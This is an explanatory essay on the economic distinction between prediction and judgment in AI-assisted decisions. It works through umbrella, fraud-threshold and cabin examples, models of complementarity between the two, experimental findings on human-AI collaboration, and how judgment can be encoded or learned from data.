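# Prediction and Judgment in AI-Driven Decisions: How Judgment Is Automated by Degrees, and Why Utility Functions Are Hard to Learn from Data

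## What is the difference between prediction and judgment?

Economists who study artificial intelligence often divide a decision into prediction and judgment. Prediction means using known information to fill in missing information, such as whether it will rain this afternoon or whether a tumour is malignant. Judgment means deciding how much each possible result of each possible action is worth to the person choosing. Three economists at the University of Toronto, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, proposed this division in 2016 to explain how machine learning changes decisions. They argued that machine learning had made prediction cheap but that somebody still had to supply the judgment.

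Their usual illustration is the choice of whether to carry an umbrella on a walk. Suppose the chance of rain is one in four. This prediction is the same for everyone, but it does not settle what to do, because people differ in how much they mind getting wet and how much they mind carrying things. The accountancy body ICAEW published an extract from the three economists' book *Prediction Machines* (2018) as *AI is not magic*. In it, a walker scores being dry with empty hands at 10, being dry but carrying an umbrella at 8, and being wet at 0. Taking the umbrella is worth 8 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if it is sunny and 0 if it rains, an average of 7.5, so this walker takes it. Someone who hates carrying an umbrella might score that outcome at 6 and would leave it at home, which is still worth 7.5 on average. Both choices are correct given the same forecast, because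 the walkers value the outcomes differently.

### The decision in symbols

The decision-maker chooses an action x from a set of options X. The state θ is the fact that matters to the decision but that nobody knows for certain at the time. In the umbrella case, the state is rain or sun. The utility function, or payoff function, u(x, θ) is the value to the decision-maker of taking action x when the state turns out to be θ. The walker's payoffs of 10, 8 and 0 are values of this function.

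Before choosing, the decision-maker may receive a signal s, such as a weather forecast or the output of a machine-learning model. The probability that the decision-maker attaches to each state after seeing the signal is the belief, F(θ|s). The best action is then the one with the highest expected payoff:

choose x in X to maximize ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ|s)

With only two states, the integral is a weighted average, like the walker's ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 0. Prediction supplies the weights, ¾ and ¼, and judgment supplies the numbers they multiply, 10 and 0.

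In this set-up the action does not affect the state, since carrying an umbrella does not cause rain. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) had already used umbrellas to make that point in *Prediction Policy Problems*. In their example, one policymaker must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, and so needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Another sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella, which only requires knowing how likely rain is. They described the payoff function as "known" in both cases, but only in brackets.

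That is the normal assumption in statistical decision theory, and in applied work it can hide important judgments. Kleinberg and colleagues' example concerned hip and knee replacements among older Americans. Recovery takes months, so a patient who dies soon after the operation bears the pain and gets little of the benefit. They trained a model to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery, and counted the operations on those patients as futile. The probability of death is a prediction, but the view that an operation is not worth having if the patient dies within the year is a judgment. The researchers made it beforehand, using clinical studies of how long disability lasts. They noted that they could have derived a break-even point from data instead.

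In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) drop the assumption that a decision-maker already knows u(x, θ). In their account, a person has to work out the payoff for each combination of action and state, which takes time and effort. They call this process judgment, and they deliberately limit the term to the discovery of payoffs. They make an exception for an action that has the same payoff in every state, as carrying the umbrella does for the walker, and presume that its payoff is already known.

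### Credit-card fraud and the threshold

Agrawal and colleagues separate prediction from judgment using the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card transaction. The transaction is either legitimate or fraudulent (the state), and the bank can approve or refuse it (the action). If the bank knew the state for certain, it would approve every legitimate transaction and refuse every fraudulent one. To do so, it would need to know only which action is better in each state.

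Uncertainty makes the bank's problem harder because the bank can now make two errors and has to know how bad each one is. It can refuse a legitimate transaction (a false positive) or approve a fraudulent one (a false negative). The costs of these errors are c_FP and c_FN, respectively, each measured against the right decision in the same state.

| | Legitimate | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | c_FN |
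| Refuse | c_FP | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the transaction is fraudulent. Refusing it carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and approving it carries an expected cost of p × c_FN. Refusing is at least as good when

(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

Moving the terms in p to one side gives c_FP ≤ p × (c_FP + c_FN), and so the bank should refuse if

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold, the probability of fraud at which the bank switches from approving a payment to refusing it. If a wrongly refused payment costs 1 and a missed fraud costs 9, the threshold is 0.10. The bank should then refuse a payment with a 15 percent chance of fraud, even though it is very probably honest, because approving it has an expected cost of 1.35 and refusing it has one of 0.85. If the two errors were equally costly, the threshold would be 0.50 and the bank would approve the same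 payment. A bank that put the cost of a missed fraud at 99 would refuse any payment with at least a 1 percent chance of fraud.

When p is 0 or 1, all these banks make the same decision, because the formula gives the same result for any positive costs. A bank that always knew the state would therefore need only a ranking of its actions. The sizes of the payoffs matter only when p lies between 0 and 1, and even then the bank doesn't need the full table. Doubling both costs leaves the threshold unchanged, so the bank only has to discover their ratio, which is how many wrongly refused customers are as bad as one missed fraud. An outsider who learned the bank's threshold could use the formula to calculate that ratio.

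The same rule applies to the umbrella. For the first walker, carrying it on a dry day lowers utility by 10 − 8 = 2 and going without it on a wet day lowers utility by 8 − 0 = 8, so the threshold is 2/(2 + 8), a 20 percent chance of rain. For the umbrella hater, the losses are 4 and 6, so the threshold is 40 percent. Both would leave the umbrella at home if they were sure of sun and take it if they were sure of rain. At a 25 percent chance of rain, which falls between their thresholds, the first walker takes the umbrella and the umbrella hater leaves it at home.

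The ratio between the cost of declining a legitimate charge and the cost of approving a fraudulent one is hard to estimate. A customer whose card is declined at a shop may ignore it or may switch banks for thirty years. In *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, Andrea Prat (2019), an economist at Columbia University, found the fraud example convincing because the long-term cost of either error is far from obvious. Almost all economists, computer scientists and decision scientists assume that the payoff function is known, which Prat called highly unrealistic.

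### What the grades are worth

The number of payoffs grows with the number of states and actions. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a scan that shows a mass in a patient's liver. A machine might report a 66.6 percent chance that the mass is benign, a 33.3 percent chance that it is malignant and a 0.1 percent chance that it is not real. To decide on a biopsy, somebody has to work out the value of doing one and of doing nothing in each of the three states. The image contains none of these six payoffs. It is also unclear who should supply them. The radiologist reads the scan, but a physician later in the process, who knows the patient, may be better placed to weigh an unnecessary operation against a missed cancer.

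Prat gives an example in which the prediction could be very good and still leave the decision open. Many universities were turning to AI to choose among applicants. A university has records of its students' characteristics at application and their later grades, so it can train a model to predict an applicant's future grades. It has grades only for applicants who were admitted and chose to enrol, which complicates the statistics, but Prat is willing to suppose that the predictions are fairly accurate. The university still does not know what admitting a student with high grades is worth to it. In the long term, it wants graduates who become inspiring, successful and ethical people and who add to its reputation and finances. Grades are probably connected with that, but nobody is sure how.

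A university could avoid the difficulty by telling its admissions office to admit whoever will get the highest grades. Prat notes that anyone can then check whether the office has done its job, but that the office may do it well and bring the university little closer to what it wants. Someone still made the judgment, perhaps without much thought, when the university chose grades as the goal.

Prat's university example separates prediction from judgment less cleanly than the fraud example does. The university does not know how often students with high grades become the graduates it hopes for, but that is a factual question, and with long enough records one could try to predict the answer. More data on graduates' careers would not settle how the university ranks a famous graduate against a generous one, or either against a decent schoolteacher. Prat treats both questions as judgment and thinks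 that AI can answer neither. This is defensible under the definition in the 2019 chapter, since whatever links an action and a state to a payoff belongs to u(x, θ). But the boundary then depends on where one stops describing the state. The careers that follow are part of the payoff if the state is "will get high grades", but part of the prediction if it is "will become a distinguished alumna".

### How the terms developed

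The narrow definition took a few years to settle. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016) set out the idea in *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, which the *Harvard Business Review* published online that November. They split every human activity into data, prediction, judgment, action and outcome. In a visit to the doctor, the X-rays and blood tests are the data and the diagnosis is the prediction. Judgment is the conversation in which the doctor weighs the options in light of the patient's age, lifestyle and family, and asks how the patient feels about the risks and side effects. The treatment is the action, and the hoped-for outcome is recovery.

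In the 2016 draft of *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2016), people exercise judgment when they cannot describe the objective of a decision well enough to code it. The paper models a choice between a safe action and a risky one. The risky action may carry a hidden opportunity that raises its payoff or a hidden cost that lowers it, and judgment is the ability to notice these. The revised version (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) keeps the hidden costs and opportunities but describes judgment more generally, as coming to understand the payoff of each action in each state. *Prediction Machines*, published the same year for a business audience, uses a computer science term, "reward function", for what people work out through judgment.

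The distinction is now taught in a textbook for students of business and economics, Gans's *Microeconomics of AI*, which treats judgment as the evaluation of payoffs. Kasy (2026), in *Book review*, praises this emphasis but thinks it leaves out a conflict. The algorithms that filter social media typically maximize engagement and, in the end, advertising revenue. Even if the engineers judged the company's payoffs well, the public may have reason to object, because the company receives those payoffs while the effects on democracy and mental health fall on everyone else. In the notation above, u always represents someone's payoffs, but the formula doesn't specify whose payoffs it should represent.

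### Wisdom, taste and forecasting skill

In ordinary English, "judgment" covers much more than payoffs, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have sometimes used the word that broadly. In *What to Expect From Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an article for managers, they listed ethical judgment, emotional intelligence, artistic taste and skill in defining tasks among the forms of judgment that might become more valuable. More recently, in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, they added "opportunity judgment", the ability to recognise a chance to start or improve a process. Most of these abilities don't consist of finding the value of u(x, θ). For example, a nurse who comforts a frightened patient well is carrying out an action skilfully, and an investor known for sound judgment about which companies will grow is good at what the economists call prediction.

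Wisdom in the everyday sense usually mixes prediction and judgment. An experienced doctor who says that an eighty-year-old patient should probably avoid surgery draws on both a belief about how people of that age recover and a view of what a few more months in hospital would mean to this patient. A reader who commented under Agrawal and Goldfarb's essay asked why it put age and lifestyle under judgment, since they are simply more data for predicting an outcome. This is a good criticism of the essay's example, because the patient's age does help to predict the result of the treatment. Judgment in the narrow sense concerns how the patient feels about living with that result.

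Taste is closer to the narrow meaning of judgment. In *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, a May 2026 episode of the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, Goldfarb argued that if machines exist to serve human wants, then even at the very limit they still need people's judgment to know what those wants are. Co-host Seth Benzell asked whether he meant taste literally, as in liking a food and wanting more of it, and Goldfarb accepted this as one example.

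Benzell then tried to find a human contribution that the two categories miss. Suppose a system has learned from past data that a street full of umbrellas means rain. During the Hong Kong protests, people carried umbrellas as a political symbol, so the system would have wrongly inferred rain. Benzell suggested that noticing the change in context might be a kind of judgment, or taste, in which people have the advantage. Goldfarb disagreed and called the error a failure of prediction, because the system was wrong about the weather, whatever the reason.

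Judgment here means deciding how much an error matters. Suppose an automatic sprinkler stays off because its system predicts rain from the umbrellas in the street, but the umbrellas belong to protesters and the plants die. Somebody has to decide whether that is bad enough to justify a better forecasting system, a walk outside to look at the sky, or running the sprinkler regardless. Under the threshold formula, if watering in the rain wastes 1 unit of value and failing to water on a dry day loses 49, the sprinkler should run whenever the chance of a dry day is at least 1/50. An owner who is 95 percent sure of rain should therefore still turn it on, which will save the plants on the day of the protest even if the owner never thought about protests.

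Benzell posed a more abstract puzzle about an object that is green until 2029 and blue from then on. Before 2029, nobody can tell it apart from an ordinary green object. Goldfarb again said that choosing the wrong description is a prediction failure, and that deciding whether anyone should care is judgment. Nobody needs to plan for finding a black swan among white ones. A financial crisis is as hard to foresee but far more expensive, and deciding how much to spend on guarding against one takes judgment.

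The reply keeps the definitions consistent, but it makes judgment narrower than most people take it to be. Every question of fact counts as prediction, including how other people will react. Prat, for instance, points out that fraudsters change their methods once a bank installs a detection algorithm, and says that this complicates the bank's judgment. By Goldfarb's test, working out what the fraudsters will do next is prediction, however little data there is. Deciding how much to guard against a shift in context also takes some prediction, since it depends on how often contexts shift, and only the costs in that calculation are a matter of judgment.

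Goldfarb's other host, Andrey Fradkin, doubted that even this part was beyond machines. A current AI system that was unsure about the umbrellas could check the forecast or the news, and it would already be weighing how much an error would matter when it decided whether to check. Goldfarb answered that as long as the system is imperfect, somebody has to decide how to act on its remaining errors, and that people who build a model exercise judgment when they choose which of its failures are worth fixing. He also accepted that a machine can learn to predict judgment with enough data. His Toronto colleague Kevin Bryan, a guest on Justified Posteriors a few weeks later, called judgment "a sliding scale", and the 2016 essay had already acknowledged that the line between prediction and judgment was not clear cut.

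## Does better prediction make human judgment more valuable?

When one input to a task becomes cheap, the inputs used alongside it can gain or lose value. Economists call two inputs complements if having more of one raises the return to the other, and substitutes if it lowers that return. Agrawal and colleagues give the spreadsheet as an example. Bookkeepers used to spend much of their time recalculating figures whenever an assumption changed. Spreadsheets took over that work, but they made the accountants and analysts who used the figures more productive. The three economists built a small model to find out whether cheap prediction would do the same for judgment.

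### A model with two states

A person chooses between a safe action, which always pays S, and a risky action, whose payoff depends on which of two states occurs. In each state the risky action pays either a high amount R or a low amount r, where R > S > r, and the person does not yet know which. They assign probability v to the high payoff in each state, and learning the payoff in one state does not change that probability for the other. Prediction reveals which state will occur, and judgment reveals what the risky action would pay in a given state.

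Suppose someone can spend a free weekend at home, which is worth 6 to them, or at a lakeside cabin, which is worth 10 if they enjoy it and 0 if they don't. The weather will be dry (state 1, with probability μ = 0.55) or wet (state 2). They have never thought about whether they would enjoy the cabin in either kind of weather, so they assume an even chance of enjoying it in each. In symbols, R = 10, S = 6, r = 0 and v = 0.5.

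Agrawal and colleagues make two assumptions that keep the safe action as the default:

vR + (1 − v)r ≤ S

max{μR + (1 − μ)r, μr + (1 − μ)R} ≤ S

The first holds here because the cabin is worth 5 on average to someone who knows nothing about it, and staying at home is worth 6. The second concerns someone who knows they would enjoy the cabin in only one kind of weather. Without a forecast, the trip is worth 5.5 to them if they enjoy it in dry weather and 4.5 if they enjoy it in wet weather, so they also stay at home.

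With neither prediction nor judgment, the person stays at home and gets 6. A perfect weather forecast alone does not change this, because the cabin is still worth only 5 on average whether the forecast is dry or wet.

Now suppose that judgment takes no effort, so the person knows whether they would enjoy the cabin in each kind of weather. There are four equally likely cases.

| Enjoys the cabin in | Judgment alone | Judgment and a perfect forecast |
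|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of weather | 10 | 10 |
| Dry weather only | 6 | 8.2 |
| Wet weather only | 6 | 7.8 |
| Neither | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 7 | 8 |

Judgment alone raises the expected payoff from 6 to 7, because it shows which people should go whatever the weather. Adding the forecast raises it to 8. The forecast is worth 1 to someone with judgment and nothing to someone without it, so judgment is worth 1 without the forecast and 2 with it. All of the forecast's value comes from the two middle rows, where the right choice depends on the weather. In general, the forecast is worth v(1 − v)(R − S) to someone with free judgment, which is greatest when v is one half.

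Prediction is worth nothing by itself here because the weekender starts out knowing so little. Unlike the bank in the fraud example, they don't know which action is better in each state, and the model assigns them the same guess, v, for both kinds of weather. If they suspected they would prefer the cabin in dry weather, with a 70 percent chance of enjoying it then and a 30 percent chance in wet weather, a forecast alone would raise their expected payoff from 6 to 6.55. With free judgment, the forecast would add about 1.24 instead of 0.55, so prediction and judgment would still be complements. But most people have a rough idea of the payoffs in most decisions, and that is enough to make prediction useful by itself.

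### When judgment takes time

Judgment is not free in the full model. In each period that the person spends thinking about a state, there is a probability λ that they work out what the risky action would pay in it. If they fail, they have to wait for the next period, and a payoff one period later is worth only δ times as much, where δ is below 1. The expected value of one unit of payoff after the wait is

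λ̂ = λ + (1 − λ)δλ + (1 − λ)²δ²λ + … = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

Someone who always works out the answer at once has a λ̂ of 1. If δ is 0.9 and the person has a 50 percent chance of working it out in each period, λ̂ is about 0.91, so the delay reduces their payoff by about 9 percent.

A person with a perfect forecast needs to think only about the weather that is coming. Thinking about it is worth 8λ̂, compared with 6 for staying at home without thinking, so it is worthwhile only if λ̂ is at least 0.75.

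Without a forecast, the person can use judgment in two ways. One is to think about whether they would enjoy the cabin in dry weather, which is more likely, and go if they would, even though it might rain. The trip is then worth 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 5 = 7.75 on average. Half the time they will find they wouldn't enjoy it and stay home for 6, so this plan is worth 6.875λ̂ overall. That is better than not thinking when λ̂ is above about 0.873.

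Alternatively, after finding that they like the cabin in dry weather, they can think about wet weather before deciding. That plan is worth 4λ̂² + 3λ̂ and is the best one when λ̂ is above about 0.969. λ̂ is squared because the person may have to wait twice. If they find they would dislike the cabin in dry weather, they should stop there, since a 45 percent chance of rain is too small to justify the trip even if they love the rain.

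| λ̂ | Best payoff without a forecast | Best payoff with a perfect forecast | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 6.00 | 6.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 6.19 | 7.20 | 1.01 |
| 0.97 | 6.67 | 7.76 | 1.09 |
| 1.00 | 7.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

Agrawal and colleagues vary the quality of prediction by supposing that a perfect forecast arrives with probability e and that otherwise the person has no forecast. Prediction and judgment are then complements where the last column rises with λ̂ and substitutes where it falls. In this example, they are complements when λ̂ is between 0.75 and about 0.97. With a forecast, the person does not have to work out how they would feel about weather that never comes. At the lower end of that range, thinking is worthwhile only with a forecast.

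When λ̂ is above 0.97, prediction and judgment become substitutes. A person without a forecast is willing to think about both kinds of weather, so thinking faster may help them twice, while it helps a person with a forecast only once. Near the top of the range, raising λ̂ by 0.01 adds about 0.11 to the payoff without a forecast and 0.08 to the payoff with one. A person with good enough judgment can partly make up for the lack of a forecast by working out whether the weather matters at all.

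Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and judgment are generally complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult". This is compatible with their formal result that the two are complements below an upper limit on λ̂ and substitutes above it. Judgment is harder when λ̂ is lower, so the quoted condition sets a lower limit. Below that limit (0.75 here), nobody uses judgment, and a slight improvement in one input does not raise the return to the other. Above the upper limit, judgment is so easy that the inputs are substitutes at the margin. With δ at 0.9, they are complements for anyone whose chance of working out a payoff in a given period is between about 23 and 76 percent.

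The substitution between prediction and very fast judgment is also slight. The value of the forecast falls from a peak of about 1.09 to 1.00, whereas it is zero for someone whose judgment is too slow to use. A person deciding whether to develop judgment at all should expect better forecasts to make it more worthwhile. Better forecasts would reduce the return to getting faster only for someone who already judges almost instantly.

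### Learning from experience

In this model, the person forgets what they have worked out after each decision and has to work it out again the next time. *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) instead assumes that people remember payoffs but can learn them only by experiencing a state. One of two equally likely states arises each period. An AI system reveals the state at the start of the period, and the person has a probability λ of learning the risky action's payoff in that state. Someone who doesn't know which state they are in learns nothing, because they can't tell which state's payoff they have experienced.

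Prediction is more useful at the beginning of this process than in the first model, because without it there would be no judgment. But that judgment can then make prediction unnecessary. Once the weekender has learned about both kinds of weather, there is a one in four chance that they like the cabin in both and a one in four chance that they like it in neither. In either case they have a dominant action, one that is best in every state, so they no longer need a forecast. Only those who like the cabin in just one kind of weather continue to need the service. Their share of the original users is 2v(1 − v), which is never more than half and is 18 percent when v is 0.9.

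This limits what a company selling predictions by subscription can charge. A fully experienced user who still needs the forecast would pay up to half of R − S per period, which is 2 in the example. But a user who has so far learned only that they dislike the cabin in the rain has less to look forward to, and will cancel if the price is too high. A far-sighted seller does best by keeping such people, because some of them will turn out to need forecasts permanently. When v is one half, the most it can charge is

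p = λ(R − S) / (2(λ + 4(1 − δ)))

With λ at 0.5 and δ at 0.95, that is about 1.43. The seller gives up more than a quarter of what its long-term customers would pay so that newer ones can finish learning.

The person could also learn by going to the cabin to see what it is like. Each first visit in a given kind of weather lowers their expected payoff by 1, from the 6 they would have had at home to 5 at the cabin. Someone who kept going without any forecast, and enjoyed every weekend, could eventually conclude that the weather didn't matter. Agrawal and colleagues mention this possibility but do not work out how far it would reduce demand.

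### Two types of judgment

The models discussed so far treat judgment as a single skill. Agrawal and colleagues' *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* separates the ability to notice hidden opportunities from the ability to notice hidden costs, and finds that better prediction affects the two in opposite ways.

In this model the risky action normally pays R in a good state and r in a bad one, and the states are equally likely. Sometimes a hidden opportunity adds Δ to the payoff in the good state, and sometimes a hidden cost subtracts Δ from it. Take R = 10, r = 0 and a safe payoff of S = 6 again, with Δ = 6. Without a prediction, the person chooses the safe action, because the risky one is worth 5 on average. A hidden opportunity raises that average to 8, so someone who notices it switches to the risky action and gains 2. Noticing a hidden cost gains them nothing, because they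 would have chosen the safe action anyway.

A perfect prediction reverses this. The person now takes the risky action whenever the state is good, so noticing a hidden opportunity no longer changes what they do. Noticing a hidden cost does, because the cost reduces the risky action's payoff to 4, and they can get 6 by switching to the safe action. The good state occurs half the time, so when a hidden cost is present, the ability to notice it is worth 1 on average. The value of noticing opportunities falls from 2 to 0.

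For someone equally good at both, better prediction raises the return to judgment only if

S − r > 2(R − S)

that is, if the possible loss from the risky action is more than twice the possible gain. Here the loss is 6 and the gain is 4, so better prediction makes this person's judgment less valuable overall. If the risky action paid −3 in the bad state, the loss would be 9 and the result would go the other way.

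In slides for a 2018 workshop, Agrawal and colleagues applied this to radiology. The safe action is an invasive procedure to examine a mass, and the risky one is to wait and see whether more symptoms develop. As scans are read more accurately, doctors can tell more patients to wait. It then becomes more valuable for a doctor to notice reasons not to wait, such as that a patient lives alone and would be slow to report a new symptom. A doctor who was good at spotting patients who could safely avoid the procedure would have less to add.

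People with many decisions to oversee may not use their judgment even where it is valuable. In the same paper, Agrawal and colleagues assume that the more kinds of decision a person monitors, the less likely they are to spot a hidden cost in any one of them. The person then does best by monitoring only the decisions with a large Δ and leaving the rest to the machine, including some they would have made better themselves. Monitoring those too would make them worse at the decisions that matter more.

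*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), by the same three economists, divides judgment differently. Agrawal and colleagues consider a worker who improves a piece of work in rounds, with help from a tool such as design software or an AI system. Opportunity judgment is the ability to see something else worth improving, which gives the worker another round. (It has little to do with the earlier paper's hidden opportunities, which are unexpected benefits of a single action.) Payoff judgment is knowing what to do with the result, as when a doctor can identify a treatment from a diagnosis.

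Opportunity judgment always complements a tool that makes each round more rewarding, because people with better opportunity judgment find more rounds to do. Payoff judgment, the ability to make use of a success, may not complement the tool, because people put in less effort when they have a better tool. If the tool's contribution outweighs the lost effort, the work succeeds more often, and people with better payoff judgment gain most. In one version of the model, the two effects cancel exactly. The worker aims for the same chance of success as before and uses the tool only to save effort. That saving is the same however good their payoff judgment is.

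### What experiments have found

A direct test of these models would vary the quality of the predictions people receive and how well they know their own payoffs, to check whether better predictions help more when people know their payoffs well. Such tests are scarce. Agrawal and colleagues say few studies even separate the skill of carrying out a task from the two types of judgment, and they name one exception.

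That exception is a randomized trial at a debating competition. Roldán-Monés (2024), in *When GenAI increases inequality*, gave some students a generative AI tool to prepare for one-on-one debates. According to Esade's *Can generative AI increase inequalities in the workplace?*, the trial ran for three days and involved 142 undergraduates in law, economics and business. The more able students gained significantly more from the tool. Weaker debaters mainly became clearer, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that clarity is a matter of execution, where the tool can replace skill, and that the other qualities depend on judgment, which the tool makes more productive.

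Their interpretation is reasonable, but the trial did not measure judgment separately. A student who refutes an argument well may be good at predicting what an opponent will say or what will persuade the judges, which is different from knowing the payoffs.

A field experiment in telemarketing has the same limitation. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on employment, describes how Jia and colleagues randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents, who worked either with or without a custom-built chatbot. The more skilled agents benefited disproportionately. Agrawal and colleagues cite several other workplace studies that found AI tools substituted for skill and experience. The model is consistent with both results because, under it, a tool can help weak workers with execution and strong ones with judgment. This also makes the model hard to refute until somebody measures both skills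 separately.

Other experiments test the models' assumption that people use predictions well. In the two-state model, the weekender believes the forecast and acts on it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists AI predictions in some cases and contextual information about the patient in others. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. If better predictions do not lead to better decisions, they cannot raise the return to knowing the payoffs, however strong the complementarity is in the models.

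In an online experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), people checked factual claims with the help of AI predictions. Participants gave the predictions too little weight, more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI, and they tried less hard when the AI was confident. The best policy the researchers found was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and to pass the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction.

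The 2025 model assumes this drop in effort, which can be large enough to do harm. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 recruiters to evaluate 44 job applications. The recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. In the model, payoff judgment and the tool stop being complements when the tool's contribution does not make up for the lost effort, as happened in this experiment.

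Predictions can also fail to help because they repeat what people already believe. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that someone who is unsure how good an AI system is can safely gain from it if its errors tend to run in the opposite direction to their own. If both tend to err in the same direction, the AI has to be better, or the person worse, before relying on it is a safe improvement. Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with forecasts from GPT-5 models. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science survey experiments.

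Asking the model to take a contrarian view lowered these figures to 0.50 and −0.34. Even so, a cautious combination of the two forecasts barely improved on statistically corrected human forecasts for ForecastBench, and reduced the squared error by about 6 percent for the survey experiments. Byun and Wilder study whether a second prediction adds to the first. We can learn little about payoffs from their results, because their forecasters were trying only to be accurate and had no preferences to discover.

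The same is true of the radiologists and fact-checkers. These experiments show that people's probability estimates, which are the weights in the expected-payoff formula, often improve less than they should when people have access to AI. Researchers still rely mostly on theory to judge how much more valuable those estimates would be to people who knew their payoffs better.

### Is organization the real bottleneck?

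Kevin Bryan, the Toronto economist who called judgment a sliding scale, thinks the argument about complements leaves out the main obstacle. He said on Justified Posteriors that the difficulty of integrating AI into organizations is the main limit on its value, and he thought Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would now agree. They have conceded something similar. A review from the IET, an engineering institution, quotes "We were wrong" from the preface to *Power and Prediction*, their sequel to *Prediction Machines*.

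Bryan describes four stages in the adoption of any technology. First, individuals use it to do their existing tasks more efficiently, as a programmer does with a coding assistant. Next, a whole group uses it for an existing task. Then an organization takes up a new task that the technology has made worthwhile. In the last stage, new tasks also require outsiders, such as suppliers or regulators, to change, as with container shipping and self-driving taxis. Bryan had not met a large, established organization that had reached the third stage for anything important. He had ridden in a Waymo self-driving car ten years earlier, and there were still none in Toronto.

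Adoption figures fit this account. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organizations, cites a study of S&P 500 companies between 2016 and 2025, which found that 11 percent had integrated AI deeply into their business processes and 10 percent used it in production or in delivering services. A field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups gives stronger evidence, because the researchers told only some of the firms how others had reorganized their work around AI. Those firms found 44 percent more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest.

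But finding where AI would be useful in a business is close to what Agrawal and colleagues call opportunity judgment, so the startup experiment supports their account as well as Bryan's. The two accounts also overlap in medicine. The 2025 paper measures payoff judgment by the chance that a doctor can act on a diagnosis, and Agrawal and colleagues conclude that hospitals may need to give more staff the authority to prescribe. If a nurse knows which drug a patient needs but isn't allowed to prescribe it, the obstacle is organizational, but in the model it counts as a lack of judgment.

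Slow adoption is also weak evidence about its cause. A city may keep out self-driving cars because of its institutions, or because its residents think a death caused by a machine is worse than one caused by a human driver, which is a judgment about payoffs. Andrey Fradkin, one of the podcast's hosts, pointed out that individuals have adopted AI even faster than they adopted smartphones, so adoption is not slow everywhere. Bryan thinks organization is the larger constraint, but he also said that the need for judgment was "still pretty binding", and no one has measured the two against each other.

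Bryan's case is most persuasive where people know what they want but cannot get it. He imagines that AI has made it best for a university to spend half its budget on equipment and bring staff in and out as needed, and asks how many years the change would take. Even if the university's leaders could forecast enrolments perfectly and agreed on what each outcome was worth, tenure would still limit how quickly they could change their staff.

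## How does a judgment turn into a prediction?

Bryan used the umbrella example to explain "a sliding scale" to Justified Posteriors in mid-2026. At first only he can supply the payoffs, because he knows how much he dislikes rain. But if an AI system has data on him, including how his face looks in light and heavy rain, he said, it can predict his utility function, and the judgment passes from him to the machine.

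The walker who scored being wet at 0 might give that score only to a downpour, and score a drizzle without the umbrella at 9. Since carrying the umbrella is worth 8, they should leave it at home when the worst they can expect is drizzle. A system that had observed this person returning from enough walks could estimate both payoffs itself and advise them without asking, even though their preferences would be the same as before.

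Bryan recalled discussing this with Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb in 2016 and 2017. Their 2019 chapter nevertheless assumes that judgment is not a prediction problem. It says that an AI had no way to work out a utility function that resides with humans, except through simple experiments in closed settings. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* treats this limit as temporary. It defines judgment as an intervention that nobody can describe, because machines could learn to predict anything that people can describe. It adds that the definition works only for a fixed moment, since a machine can collect more data and improve.

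### Writing a judgment down or learning it from examples

A person can work out a judgment in advance and write it into a machine, which is called encoded judgment. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of self-driving vehicles. Trains were automated long before cars because a train on its tracks meets few situations. A car meets far more, but they argue that it is relatively easy to describe what it should do in each. For instance, it should brake hard for a child in the road but not for a plastic bag. Somebody made that judgment before the car left the factory, so on the road the car only has to predict whether the object ahead is a child or a bag.

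With predicted judgment, the machine learns from cases in which people used their judgment and estimates what they would decide in a new one, without anyone writing a rule. Agrawal and colleagues describe how this could happen in their model of hidden costs. A person sometimes overrules the machine because they have noticed a reason against the risky action, and each intervention gives the machine data to learn from. In the radiology example, if doctors kept refusing to let patients who live alone wait for further symptoms, the machine could eventually infer that waiting carries a hidden cost for such patients and stop recommending it. The doctors would not need to explain their reasons or even be fully aware of them.

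A bank could use either method to automate its decisions about card payments. It could encode its judgment by working out that a missed fraud is 9 times as bad as a wrongly refused payment and setting the threshold for refusal at a 10 percent chance of fraud. Or it could have its judgment predicted by training the machine on an experienced analyst's decisions. Suppose she approves payments with a 6 or 9 percent chance of fraud and refuses those with an 11 or 20 percent chance. Her threshold must lie between 9 and 11 percent, so she is treating a missed fraud as roughly 8 to 10 times as bad as a wrongly refused payment, though she may never have thought about that ratio. The inference assumes that her estimates of the probabilities match the machine's, which her choices alone may not reveal.

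Encoded judgment is easier to inspect, because the bank's managers can read the 10 percent rule and change it, but it covers only situations somebody thought of. Predicted judgment can extend to situations nobody described, but it may copy the analyst's mistakes along with her values. In the economists' models, human judgment is always accurate. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that real judgment has biases, and leave open whether better machine prediction would counter those biases or make them worse.

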